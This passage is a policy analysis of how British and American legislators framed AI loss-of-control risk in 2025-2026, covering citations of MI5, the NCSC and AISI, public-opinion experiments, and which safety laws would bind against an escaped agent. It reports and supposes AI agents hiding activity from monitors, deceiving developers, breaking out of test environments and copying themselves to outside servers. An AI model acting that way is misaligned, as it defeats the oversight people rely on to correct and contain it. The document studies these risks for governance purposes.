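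The week before Burnham spoke to the MPs, a hostile actor had attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, and he thought AI tools had probably helped. He told the MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to the transcript Byrne (2026) published that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he presented the figure as a sign that "something is changing", in the middle of an answer that was mainly about keeping humans in control. Earl Russell had used the Chinese espionage case similarly in January.

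The Prime Minister then set out four principles for international discussion:

- People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong, and intervene.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how well developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- AI should be a force for good, with powerful models in the hands of good actors and not bad ones.

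Only the last is about misuse. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these ideas and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The domestic commitments were again mostly about cyber attacks. Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences and promised to pass the cyber security bill. The Budget had put £500 million into cyber defence, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

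The warning became firmer as Burnham and the press repeated it. AISI's directors had twice stressed their uncertainty, and Burnham read those words out, but the statement his office released that afternoon said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, put the tipping point in the headline. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also led with loss of control. Journalists had given much less prominence to McCallum's remark about a smarter opponent, perhaps because he made it among remarks about terrorists and Russians, whereas Burnham had made control his main message.

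### Whom the MPs and ministers cited

The table counts claims about AI risk that a speaker or writer attributed to a named source. It covers Narayan's statement, the summary and opening paragraphs of the committee's report, the case Lake made before his debate, Collins's question, and Burnham's exchange with Byrne. It counts a claim with several kinds of source once under each kind, and excludes descriptions of an agency's work.

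| Record | MI5 | NCSC | AISI | AI companies | Researchers outside the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayan, 7 September | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Committee report, 18 November | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lake, before the debate of 19 November | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Collins, 19 November | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnham and Byrne, 30 November | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

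Security agencies account for three of the eleven. The committee's use of MI5 and Burnham's use of the NCSC are about people misusing AI. Narayan's is about uncontrolled agents but plays down the danger. None of the three is a warning about loss of control, whereas nearly all the citations of MI5 in the Lords were.

The numbers are very small, and another coder could reasonably change one or two of them. The committee's report also relies on oral evidence cited only in footnotes, so the table understates the witnesses' influence. Even so, AISI and the companies supplied more than half of the attributed claims, and nearly all of their claims concerned what AI systems could do or had done without human direction.

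Two of the three security citations mentioned attackers, which partly fits the suspicion about hostile-actor framing. But the citations did not displace other concerns, since Burnham and the committee both discussed loss of control within a few sentences of citing the agency.

### What turned MPs toward loss of control

McCallum's speech can't have started the debate. More than 70 MPs and peers had called for a ban on superintelligence a month earlier, and Byrne's committee had already planned its hearing. Narayan gave a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the day before McCallum's. McCallum might have added to the momentum afterwards, but nobody in these records cited him on the subject.

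The incidents are a much stronger explanation for the interest in Parliament. Narayan wrote his statement because of them, Lake built his case on them, and the committee cited them as a reason people had lost trust in AI. They do not explain everybody's interest, because ControlAI had already won many supporters in Parliament. But they seem to have brought in people with no history of campaigning on superintelligence, such as the members of a committee that deals mainly with trade and industry. They also made the subject much less embarrassing to raise. MPs need MI5's authority less than they did in January, because they can show that the risk isn't science fiction by describing an agent that broke out of a test.

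AISI mattered most to the Prime Minister. He told the committee that AISI, other leaders and conversations with the laboratories had prompted his intervention, and that even the developers were becoming worried. His office reported that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. A letter that arrived on Sunday is unlikely to have produced four principles, a cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 by Monday afternoon. AISI had probably been giving him the same advice for some time, and the letter was a version he could quote.

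AISI and the companies are also not fully separate sources, because some of AISI's evidence that AI was speeding up its own development came from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published about themselves. Byrne raised a related problem with Burnham, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. So MPs who had stopped relying on intelligence agencies for warnings about uncontrolled AI were now relying on the companies that build AI, either directly or through AISI.

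MI5 may have had more influence in private. Burnham said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking but did not say from whom, and the intelligence agencies give a Prime Minister advice that Hansard does not record.

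## Whether citing security officials changes the debate

Peers used McCallum's 2025 speech to argue about uncontrolled AI, and a Commons committee used his 2026 speech as evidence about people misusing AI. Both speeches covered both dangers, and members chose the parts they wanted, so his words alone can't explain why the two Houses used them so differently. His words may still have changed what some members said afterwards.

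### How a citation could matter

Citing a security official could make a claim easier to believe, or less embarrassing to say aloud. If so, members with no security background should need such citations most. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, warned about losing control of AI without naming any agency. A former Defence Secretary, writing for RUSI on retiring from the Lords, relied on experience in office and on the warnings of AI scientists. Baroness Harding, who had no such background to draw on, cited "the head of MI5 no less". These three cases fit the expected pattern but are far too few to establish it.

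An official could also put a subject on the agenda, so that members discuss it without quoting him. Lord Fairfax put McCallum's sentence in the title of his debate, and ten of the thirteen speakers then talked about loss of control, five of them without mentioning MI5. If the title prompted those five, a count of citations understates MI5's influence.

Or the official might simply supply good wording. Fairfax, Lord Hunt and the MP who tabled a written question in December 2025 all used the phrase "evade human oversight and control", so they didn't have to describe a complicated danger themselves. But legislators can borrow a phrase without changing their minds. In the 26 January exchange that Westminster Brief transcribed, Hunt put McCallum's sentence next to a more alarming one from AISI, and three days later he used only AISI's.

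The last way a citation could change the debate is by moving AI to a different committee. Once members treat AI as a matter for the intelligence agencies, an intelligence committee has a stronger claim to it than a commerce committee, and will invite different witnesses. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff of early AI policymaking in American state legislatures, uses the term "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the legislators, officials and lobbyists who regularly deal with one area of policy, so moving an issue between subsystems changes whose views are heard. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 shows a citation moving AI from one committee to another, and the Commons committee that said most about loss of control deals with business and trade.

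### The closest experiment on legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, others received expert information, and the control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar, according to a summary on The Living Library.

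Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 control offices had responded (an invented figure), about 13 in every 100 would have responded to each of the other emails.

One of the stories was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators engaged equally with economic and ethical framings of AI policy. The China story probably belonged to the economic framing. If so, this is some evidence against the idea that legislators pay special attention when a foreign rival is involved.

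Schiff and Schiff did not test security officials as a source, and they measured legislators' attention rather than their agreement. Some of the clicks they counted may also have come from aides. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures, roughly those with longer sessions, better pay and more staff. The effect may be stronger in Congress and Parliament because both are highly professional, but both had debated AI many times by 2026, which may weaken it.

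A better experiment would send legislators' offices the same warning under different names, such as the NSA, a technical institute or a university, and let each office choose between a briefing on hostile actors and one on loss of control. It could work with the thousands of American state legislators' offices, but Westminster is too small. If a researcher split all 650 MPs into two equal groups, and 10% of one group and 13.4% of the other responded, matching the effect of the stories, the 95% margin of error on that 3.4-point difference would be about 5 points either way.

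### What experiments on the public add

Climate change is the best comparison because it is also a danger that doesn't come from an enemy. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or American national security. They attributed the appeal to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists, so roughly 230 people read each of the eight versions. Attributing it to military officials or Republican leaders could strengthen its impact.

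People don't expect a general to warn about climate change, much as they don't expect an MI5 chief to warn about runaway AI. The result therefore supports the rival prediction, that a security official can make people take a threat more seriously even when there is no enemy behind it. It doesn't show that the official would make them think about enemies instead.

A speaker's motives also affect how much influence a statement has. Howell and Kriner (2007) compared more than 5,000 congressional speeches about the Iraq War with trends in public support for it, and ran three experiments within a national survey. They found that appeals had most influence when they came from a like-minded source or plainly conflicted with the source's own interests. McCallum's warning on AI doesn't obviously conflict with MI5's interests, since a new threat is a reason to give the agency more money. OpenAI, by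 contrast, was plainly speaking against its own interests when it admitted to MPs that more rogue AI incidents might emerge.

Party loyalty complicates the American case. *When do sources persuade*, a study of source credibility, notes that evidence for source effects is strong when the source is a politician from the reader's own party or the opposing one, and more mixed for media organisations. It does not settle which kind of source an intelligence chief is. British agency heads are career officials, but an American Director of National Intelligence is a presidential appointee, and Mark Warner told Gabbard's hearing that the agencies were no longer free to speak honestly about election interference. A Democrat who agrees with him may discount a warning about AI from the Director's office.

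*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 US survey experiment on autonomous weapons that varied the message rather than the messenger. Support was 61% when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting American soldiers and more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. Because the two descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, it is unclear how much of the 20-point gap came from the talk of protecting soldiers. Still, the result suggests that a security argument can make people more willing to accept machines that act on their own, a danger that counting citations would miss.

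Stories about hostile actors misusing AI can also increase support for broad restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support stopping AI development altogether, a measure that would also prevent loss of control. In one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a ban.

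*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that security talk weakens support for rules. Respondents in seven countries compared regulatory packages and, on average, preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The latter preference was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that national-security framing makes regulation almost impossible to defend, but if that is true, public opinion does not seem to be the reason.

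These results may not carry over to legislators, who have party positions to defend, staff to check claims, and colleagues who will remember what they said. Even among people without these constraints, answers can differ greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares responses to the same sentence calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it; in 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The surveys also differed in date and setting, so the gap isn't purely a difference between groups, but it is a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in voters would be the same size in senators.

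Little research on policymakers is available to correct estimates drawn from experiments on the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. The public experiments make it plausible that citing a respected security source makes an unfamiliar warning more persuasive, but they can't show how large the effect is in Parliament or Congress.

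### Other explanations for the same record

Members may look for quotations that fit what they already think. The opposite uses of McCallum's two speeches suggest this, as does Fairfax's long interest in AI. A researcher could look for members whose emphasis changed after they first cited an agency. A member who talked only about uncontrolled AI before quoting MI5 and mostly about terrorists afterwards would be much better evidence of influence than one who talked about uncontrolled AI throughout.

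If campaigners supply the quotations, the same wording should appear in their briefings before it appears in speeches, and members who received a briefing should cite MI5 more often than similar members who didn't. In the Lords, the peers who thanked ControlAI and those who cited MI5 overlapped only partly. To settle this, a researcher would need the dated briefings and a list of who received them.

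Companies can also supply security arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives examples from 2025, when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted a plan that would "strengthen American national security". Amazon argued that open markets and policies favouring "technological dynamism" best served the country's economic and security interests. A member of Congress who talks about China and national security may therefore be repeating a lobbyist's argument rather than an intelligence assessment. The two can sometimes be told apart because companies, unlike agencies, usually attach a request about regulation.

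AI incidents could influence officials and legislators at the same time. One way to separate the effect of an incident from that of an official's speech is to look at what happened between the two. The September 2026 call for a ban on superintelligence came after the summer's incidents but before McCallum's speech, so the speech can't have prompted it. Incidents explain the debates of January 2026 less well. The Chinese espionage campaign gave peers an example, but Fairfax and others were more worried about systems that nobody would be directing.

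A committee's remit may determine what its members discuss before anyone cites a security official. The best evidence comes from comparing what the same legislators say in different settings. Three of the senators behind the 2024 framework on extreme AI risks asked nothing about AI at the March 2026 intelligence hearing, which the war with Iran dominated. Three months later, one of them, Angus King, was criticising the government's order against Anthropic. A remit doesn't determine everything, though, since four members raised loss of control at a hearing about an arms race with China.

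### Looking for new speakers

Suppose McCallum's 2025 speech did bring new people to the subject. Some members who had never raised loss of control should then have done so after 16 October 2025, and they should have cited him. A researcher could test this in four steps:

1. List every member who raised loss of control in the year after the speech.
2. Search each member's earlier speeches and written questions, and remove anyone who had raised it before.
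3. Count how many of the remaining members cited MI5 when they first raised it.
4. Compare the number of new speakers each month with the number before the speech.

The fourth step is necessary because interest in AI was growing anyway, so some new speakers would have appeared even if McCallum had spoken only about Russia and Iran.

Hansard is public and goes back far enough for this test, but it has gaps. A recently appointed peer would look like a newcomer to the issue even after years of campaigning on it elsewhere, and a member could have signed a statement or written to a minister without speaking in the chamber.

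At most five of the nine citations in the Lords by the end of January 2026 came from peers raising the subject for the first time. Two came from ministers who were answering other peers. Fairfax says in Hansard (2026) that he had spoken on the subject before, and Viscount Camrose was the minister for AI when Britain hosted the 2023 safety summit, so he was not new to it either. The other five came from Baroness Foster, Baroness Harding, Earl Russell, Lord Hunt and the peer who sent a written question to the Home Office.

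The January debates reveal little about the earlier records of these five, so it is unclear whether any of them was a real newcomer. Foster told the committee that she had asked about AI toys before Christmas, which was a different worry. Harding thanked Fairfax for his "continued efforts on this topic", so she probably already knew of the subject, even if she hadn't spoken about it.

Many peers raised loss of control without citing MI5. Five backbench speakers did so on 8 January, and five more who had not taken part in that debate did so on 29 January (Hansard, 2026): Neville-Jones, Lord Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford, Lord Patel and Lord Markham. Some of these ten may have been new to the subject too. Those who named an authority mostly cited AI scientists or the heads of AI companies. For example, Clement-Jones cited Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Strasburger cited Geoffrey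 Hinton.

The test therefore sets an upper limit on one kind of influence but doesn't measure it. At most five peers could have taken up the subject because of MI5 and said so by the end of January. More than 100 parliamentarians already supported ControlAI's campaign in December, according to the House of Lords Library. Five more would be a small addition to that group, although five regular speakers can matter in a small debate.

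The limit doesn't cover people whom McCallum influenced indirectly. Everyone who spoke in Fairfax's debate would be in that group if Fairfax obtained the debate only because he could quote MI5, but Fairfax's earlier speeches on the subject make that doubtful.

The 2026 warnings from Gabbard and McCallum show even less sign of this kind of influence. The test requires a new speaker to cite the warning, and no legislator in the records examined cited either one when raising loss of control.

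### When officials borrow from scientists and legislators

Parliament may also influence what security officials say. The House of Lords Library states that autonomous systems could evade human oversight and control, citing a December 2023 explainer by Parliament's own science office and a government guide of December 2025. Peers could have read about the idea in the explainer, if not in those exact words, nearly two years before McCallum spoke. The Library traces worries about loss of control back to Alan Turing.

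Ministers and civil servants were already working on the problem when McCallum raised it. In autumn 2023 the science department set up a unit to coordinate work on AI risks, including loss of control. In February 2024 the government advised regulators that people must be able to step in and interrupt an AI system, however safe or autonomous it is. McCallum also suggested that the problem belonged among MI5's future responsibilities.

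McCallum's 2026 speech contains a closer parallel. In January, Foster told peers of Hinton's warning that humanity has never encountered anything with intellectual abilities superior to its own. Nine months later, McCallum made almost the same point about an "actor" smarter than people. He could have got the idea without reading Foster's speech, because Hinton had been saying such things publicly for some time. But a researcher who looked only at what legislators said after October 2026 could easily credit MI5 with an idea that had been in Hansard since January.

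A study could measure each month how much scientists, security officials and legislators talk about loss of control, and see whose talk tends to rise first. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) studies a related question about American AI policy, where groups compete to make policymakers see AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter. MI5 gives only one threat update a year, so a study of spy chiefs would have very few rises to examine. It would need to include other agencies and countries, and speeches by officials who never mentioned AI.

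An official can influence people with an idea borrowed from others. By the time Harding spoke on 8 January, colleagues had already quoted Hinton, several company chiefs and the statement on extinction risk. She cited only the head of MI5 for the danger, perhaps because citing him added something the other sources did not.

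## Which AI safety measures pass

By early December 2026 neither Parliament nor Congress had passed a law requiring AI companies to keep control of their own models. California and New York, which have no intelligence agencies, had passed laws that at least make companies plan for a loss of control and report some failures. This is roughly what we would expect if security agencies' statements led national legislators to focus on threats from enemies. But few legislators are known to have cited a security official in support of any of these measures, and several of the British measures fall short because companies can ignore them, not because they apply only to spies and criminals.

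### A test with no enemy in it

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent hides its activity from the staff who monitor it, breaks out of the test environment through a software flaw and copies itself to rented servers abroad. Nobody stole it or told it to escape. A measure passes if, in this situation, it would require somebody to report the escape, open the model to inspection or shut it down, or would give officials the power to step in.

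A measure can fail because its powers depend on a hostile actor, as those in the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models largely did. It can also fail because it binds nobody, like a testing agreement that a company can leave. Only the first kind of failure supports the suspicion about security talk. The test also doesn't measure strength, so a law with a small fine and a law that lets officials switch a model off can both pass.

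### AISI after its change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. His department said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications. Its main examples were of people using AI to make chemical and biological weapons, hack, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

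Alignment research grew after AISI changed its name, although the new name suggested it would shrink. In July 2025 AISI launched the alignment project that ministers later described to the Lords, with about £15 million. By February 2026, contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had brought the fund to £27 million. The subjects that lost out, such as bias and discrimination, were the ones Shockat Adam complained about in Westminster Hall. Alignment research might have grown even faster under the old name.

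AISI's testing fails the test for a different reason: companies can refuse it. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the Commons on 12 October 2026, that ministers had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. They succeeded, and AISI was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers would not have needed to negotiate if the government had a legal right to see the models, which is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to give it that right.

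### The AI bill that never appeared

The King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026, the government had not published a bill. Westminster Brief reported that when peers asked about this in July, the minister offered them a bill on regulation for growth. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

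The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then rejected the idea on BBC television on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that Reynolds argued a law could lose Britain its access to the most advanced models, and that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive.

A few days earlier, MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli had said in a speech that testing before release should become the norm. Among the British cases, this is the closest a security official comes to recommending a specific safety measure. Testing is useful whether or not an enemy is involved. Reynolds did not legislate despite her authority, but she may not have wanted him to, since companies can follow a norm without a law.

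Reynolds's worry about access is partly testable. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. In the European Union, which has an AI law, the figure was 11%. If that law accounts for the whole difference, it affected about one release in 25. This is a real loss of access, but much smaller than losing the frontier models altogether. The affected releases could include a few important models, though, and American companies might react differently to a British law.

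Constantin, citing a report in the Guardian, says officials have a narrower fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a regulator. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, so ministers hesitate to grant powers that would end this dependence. Liam Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

### The AI clause in the cyber bill

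The government refused to pass an AI law but added AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and drinking water, along with data centres and companies that run other organisations' computers. Organisations under the bill would have to send the NCSC and the relevant regulator a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that the duty would extend to significant incidents that compromise a system's security but have not yet disrupted any service.

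On 5 February 2026, in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, Narayan rejected amendments on reporting AI incidents. He said he shared the concern about AI, but that the bill did not specify any risk factors for reporting. A hospital would therefore have to report an incident on its network whether an escaped AI agent or a criminal caused it. The company the agent escaped from would not have to report anything.

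Some MPs wanted the bill to say more about hostile states. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that in June the Commons considered a clause requiring a review of the risks from foreign states that own or control regulated companies. Another clause would have made the government keep a register of states that threaten British cyber security, for ministers to use when giving national security directions. MPs rejected the register by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They also rejected a proposal to reduce reliance on foreign technology, by 255 to 77. The votes reveal little about MPs' fears, because governments with a majority usually defeat amendments they dislike, but they do show that targeting hostile states was not enough to get a measure passed.

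Ministers became more interested in powers over AI after the summer's incidents. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* on 4 September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were asking for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

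A draft of such powers, ControlAI's *kill switch amendment*, would let ministers make rules on incident reporting and preventing repeat incidents, and make it an offence to break them. As a last resort, ministers could close premises or turn off systems to deal with an "AI security or operational emergency". The word "operational" covers emergencies that a model causes without an attacker. But ministers could act only if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the rules or might be about to. If a company had followed every rule and its agent escaped anyway, the power might not apply unless the rules required containment.

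On 12 October Narayan announced that the government was considering how the bill could help people understand and protect against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He mentioned finding and reporting near misses, and learning from AI incidents. The government tabled its clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose more narrowly, as helping the government understand AI cyber security incidents and stop them from happening again. Ministers would consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines much less closely than a bill.

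Smith says the clause would reach AI companies through their regulated customers. If an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or builds on one whose weights are public, both the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. The government would then have wide discretion to inspect the company, test its systems and require it to run its own tests, with penalties for refusal. Smith opposes the clause and has reason to describe it broadly, but the route through customers is important because the clause would apply when a service depends on a model, even if no foreign state or criminal is involved.

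The escaped agent in the test is therefore a borderline case. No power company or hospital has used it, since its developer has not released it. But the developer probably supplies older models to many regulated organisations, and ministers might argue that this brings the whole company under their powers. The secondary legislation could settle this either way. The agent might also have been running in a data centre covered by the bill, in which case the data centre's operator would have to report a serious breach. So the clause partly passes the test. It passes more easily once a model is in use than while it is in the laboratory, where all of the summer's incidents began.

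The clause was not yet law in early December. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' latest changes to the bill on 7 December.

MI5 does not deserve the credit for the plan, which Narayan announced the day before McCallum's 2026 speech. In announcing it, Narayan referred to the AI agents he had described to the House in September. The NCSC played a larger part than MI5. It issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with AISI and two departments, and was helping to plan the government's response to agents that cause serious harm.

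### What Congress has and has not passed

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so legislators can attach measures to it that could not pass alone. The act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including artificial general intelligence. The committee has to study how the technology may develop, what adversaries are doing with it and how the Pentagon should adopt, govern and reduce the risks of systems more advanced than today's. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The committee may well discuss loss of control, but the measure fails the test because it does not require anyone outside the Pentagon to do anything.

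The same act barred the Pentagon from using AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and by certain other companies with ties to adversary countries. This measure also fails, because an American model could misbehave in the same way and remain in use. A third provision requires the Pentagon to write security standards for companies that supply it with AI, covering threats such as theft, tampering and insiders. These standards might also stop a model from escaping, but only at companies with Pentagon contracts. The previous year's act set a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That policy applies to accidents as well as attacks, but only in that one setting.

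Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems and bar developers from deploying them without taking part. Companies that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. The senators defined loss of control to include a system that acts against its operators' instructions or resists being shut down, and listed it alongside the danger of adversaries weaponizing AI. The bill would comfortably meet the test, but Congress has not passed it, and it lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

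Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that model evaluators would not need a licence. A judge could presumably accept that an escaped agent posed such a risk even if no enemy was involved. But by the time the danger was imminent, the agent might already be on somebody else's servers. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that the wording was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

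### California and New York

California's legislature passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the strictest duties for those whose annual revenue is above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The risks covered include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user.

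The plan must cover how a company secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model evades oversight. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The penalty for breaking the law can reach $1 million.

California therefore passes the test, but its reporting rules have gaps. On a strict reading, a company has to report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, provided this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The hypothetical agent hid its activity, so its developer might well have to report it. If the agent had escaped by exploiting a flaw, without deceiving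 or hurting anyone, the developer might not have to. The law also gives California no power to stop a release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it in December 2025. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The comparison only weakly supports the suspicion about security talk. California and New York differ from Britain and the federal government in many ways besides having no intelligence agencies. Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so legislators there do not have to share Reynolds's fear that the companies will withhold their best models. New York's position is more like Britain's, so its experience from 2027 will be a better test of his argument. States without intelligence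 agencies also do not always enact strong laws. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

### The measures side by side

In the table, "none known" means that no legislator or minister is known to have cited a security official in support of the measure. A full search of committee transcripts might find some cases.

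| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Security officials cited for it | Threat addressed | Would it bind with no enemy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing of models | Running | None known | Both | No, companies can refuse |
| AISI's alignment grants | Fund of £27 million | None known | Loss of control | No, it pays for research |
| UK frontier AI bill | Promised in 2024, never published | MI5, by Baroness Foster in asking for regulation | Undecided | There is no bill to apply |
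| AI clause in the UK cyber bill | Before Parliament | NCSC, as a partner in the wider plan | Both, mainly as cyber risk | Partly, through regulated services |
| ControlAI's kill switch | Proposed | None known | Both | Only if a rule may have been broken |
| UK register of hostile states | Rejected | None known | Hostile actors | No |
| Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Law | None known | Both | No, it studies the subject |
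| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | Law | None known | Hostile actors | No |
| Pentagon security standards for AI suppliers | Law | None known | Mainly hostile actors | Partly, for its suppliers |
| Export order on Anthropic's models | Lifted in June 2026 | None known | Hostile actors | Doubtful |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Not passed | None known | Both | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | None known | Catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk is imminent |
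| California's SB 53 | In force | None known | Both | Yes, for planning and some reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None known | Both | Yes, much as in California |

The enacted federal laws fail the test or pass it only in part, while the federal bill that would clearly pass it has stalled. This fits the prediction that measures follow hostile-actor framing, but the third column offers almost no evidence that citations of security officials are the reason. The British entries fit the prediction less well, because Parliament rejected the measure most plainly about hostile actors, and the AI clause does not require one.

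### Measures that work against both threats

A legislator who cares only about foreign hackers can still vote for a measure against them that also restrains uncontrolled AI. Testing is the best example. Officials check for misuse by asking a model for help with something harmful and seeing how useful the answer is. To check for loss of control, they give it an ordinary task and watch whether it cheats, hides things or tries to escape the test environment. Both tests require early access to the same model.

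Some test results help officials judge both criminal misuse and autonomous risk. According to Constantin, AISI found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. A criminal with those tools could do serious damage, and the tools could probably break out of a badly built test environment. But officials who measure only hacking skill, as under Trump's June 2026 order, could miss a model that lies to its developer.

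Incident reports serve both purposes if the law defines an incident by what happened rather than by who intended it. It also matters who has to report. Under the cyber bill's general rules, the organisation whose systems were hit must report, and it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. California requires the developer to report, and the developer is more likely to know what the agent was trying to do.

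Securing model weights can stop a spy from copying them and may also stop the model from copying itself. A limit on how much data can leave a building works equally well against both. But defences against outsiders do less against an agent that starts inside the system with valid credentials. Security against insiders is closer to what is needed, and the NCSC's advice of August 2026, which companies are free to ignore, was largely of that kind. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the agency recommended isolated environments, human oversight and tight limits on what autonomous agents can access.

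Other measures deal mainly with one threat. Export controls keep a model or its chips from foreigners, and any effect on uncontrolled AI in an American laboratory is incidental. Alignment research mainly addresses loss of control. A model that reliably does what its users want would also do what a terrorist wants, unless its developer had trained it to refuse. Limits on internal use also mostly concern loss of control, since a company's own staff are not usually hostile.

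This division is a better guide to what national governments have done than the amount of talk about China or MI5. Measures that work against both threats have become law, or come close, when someone attached them to cyber security or defence legislation. Measures that deal only with loss of control have received research money but have no legal force at national level. Only the two states require companies to manage the risks of using their own unreleased models.

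### Powers, money and votes

People who favour security framing argue that it leads to action. The cyber bill is good evidence for this, because the government would not publish an AI bill but was willing to seek powers over AI companies in a bill about protecting power stations and hospitals. According to Smith, ministers could require some developers to test their models, which is close to the duty that Reynolds called counter-productive. But ministers would choose when to use the power, whereas a duty would apply to every release.

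The funding is harder to attribute to security framing, because most of it pays for protection against hackers. The October package extended a programme in which AI had found and helped to address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. This work makes it harder for anyone, including an AI agent, to break in, but does not make an agent less likely to try. The alignment fund is a more direct example of security money helping to control AI, since AISI set it up after becoming a "security" institute, but part of the £27 million came from companies and charities.

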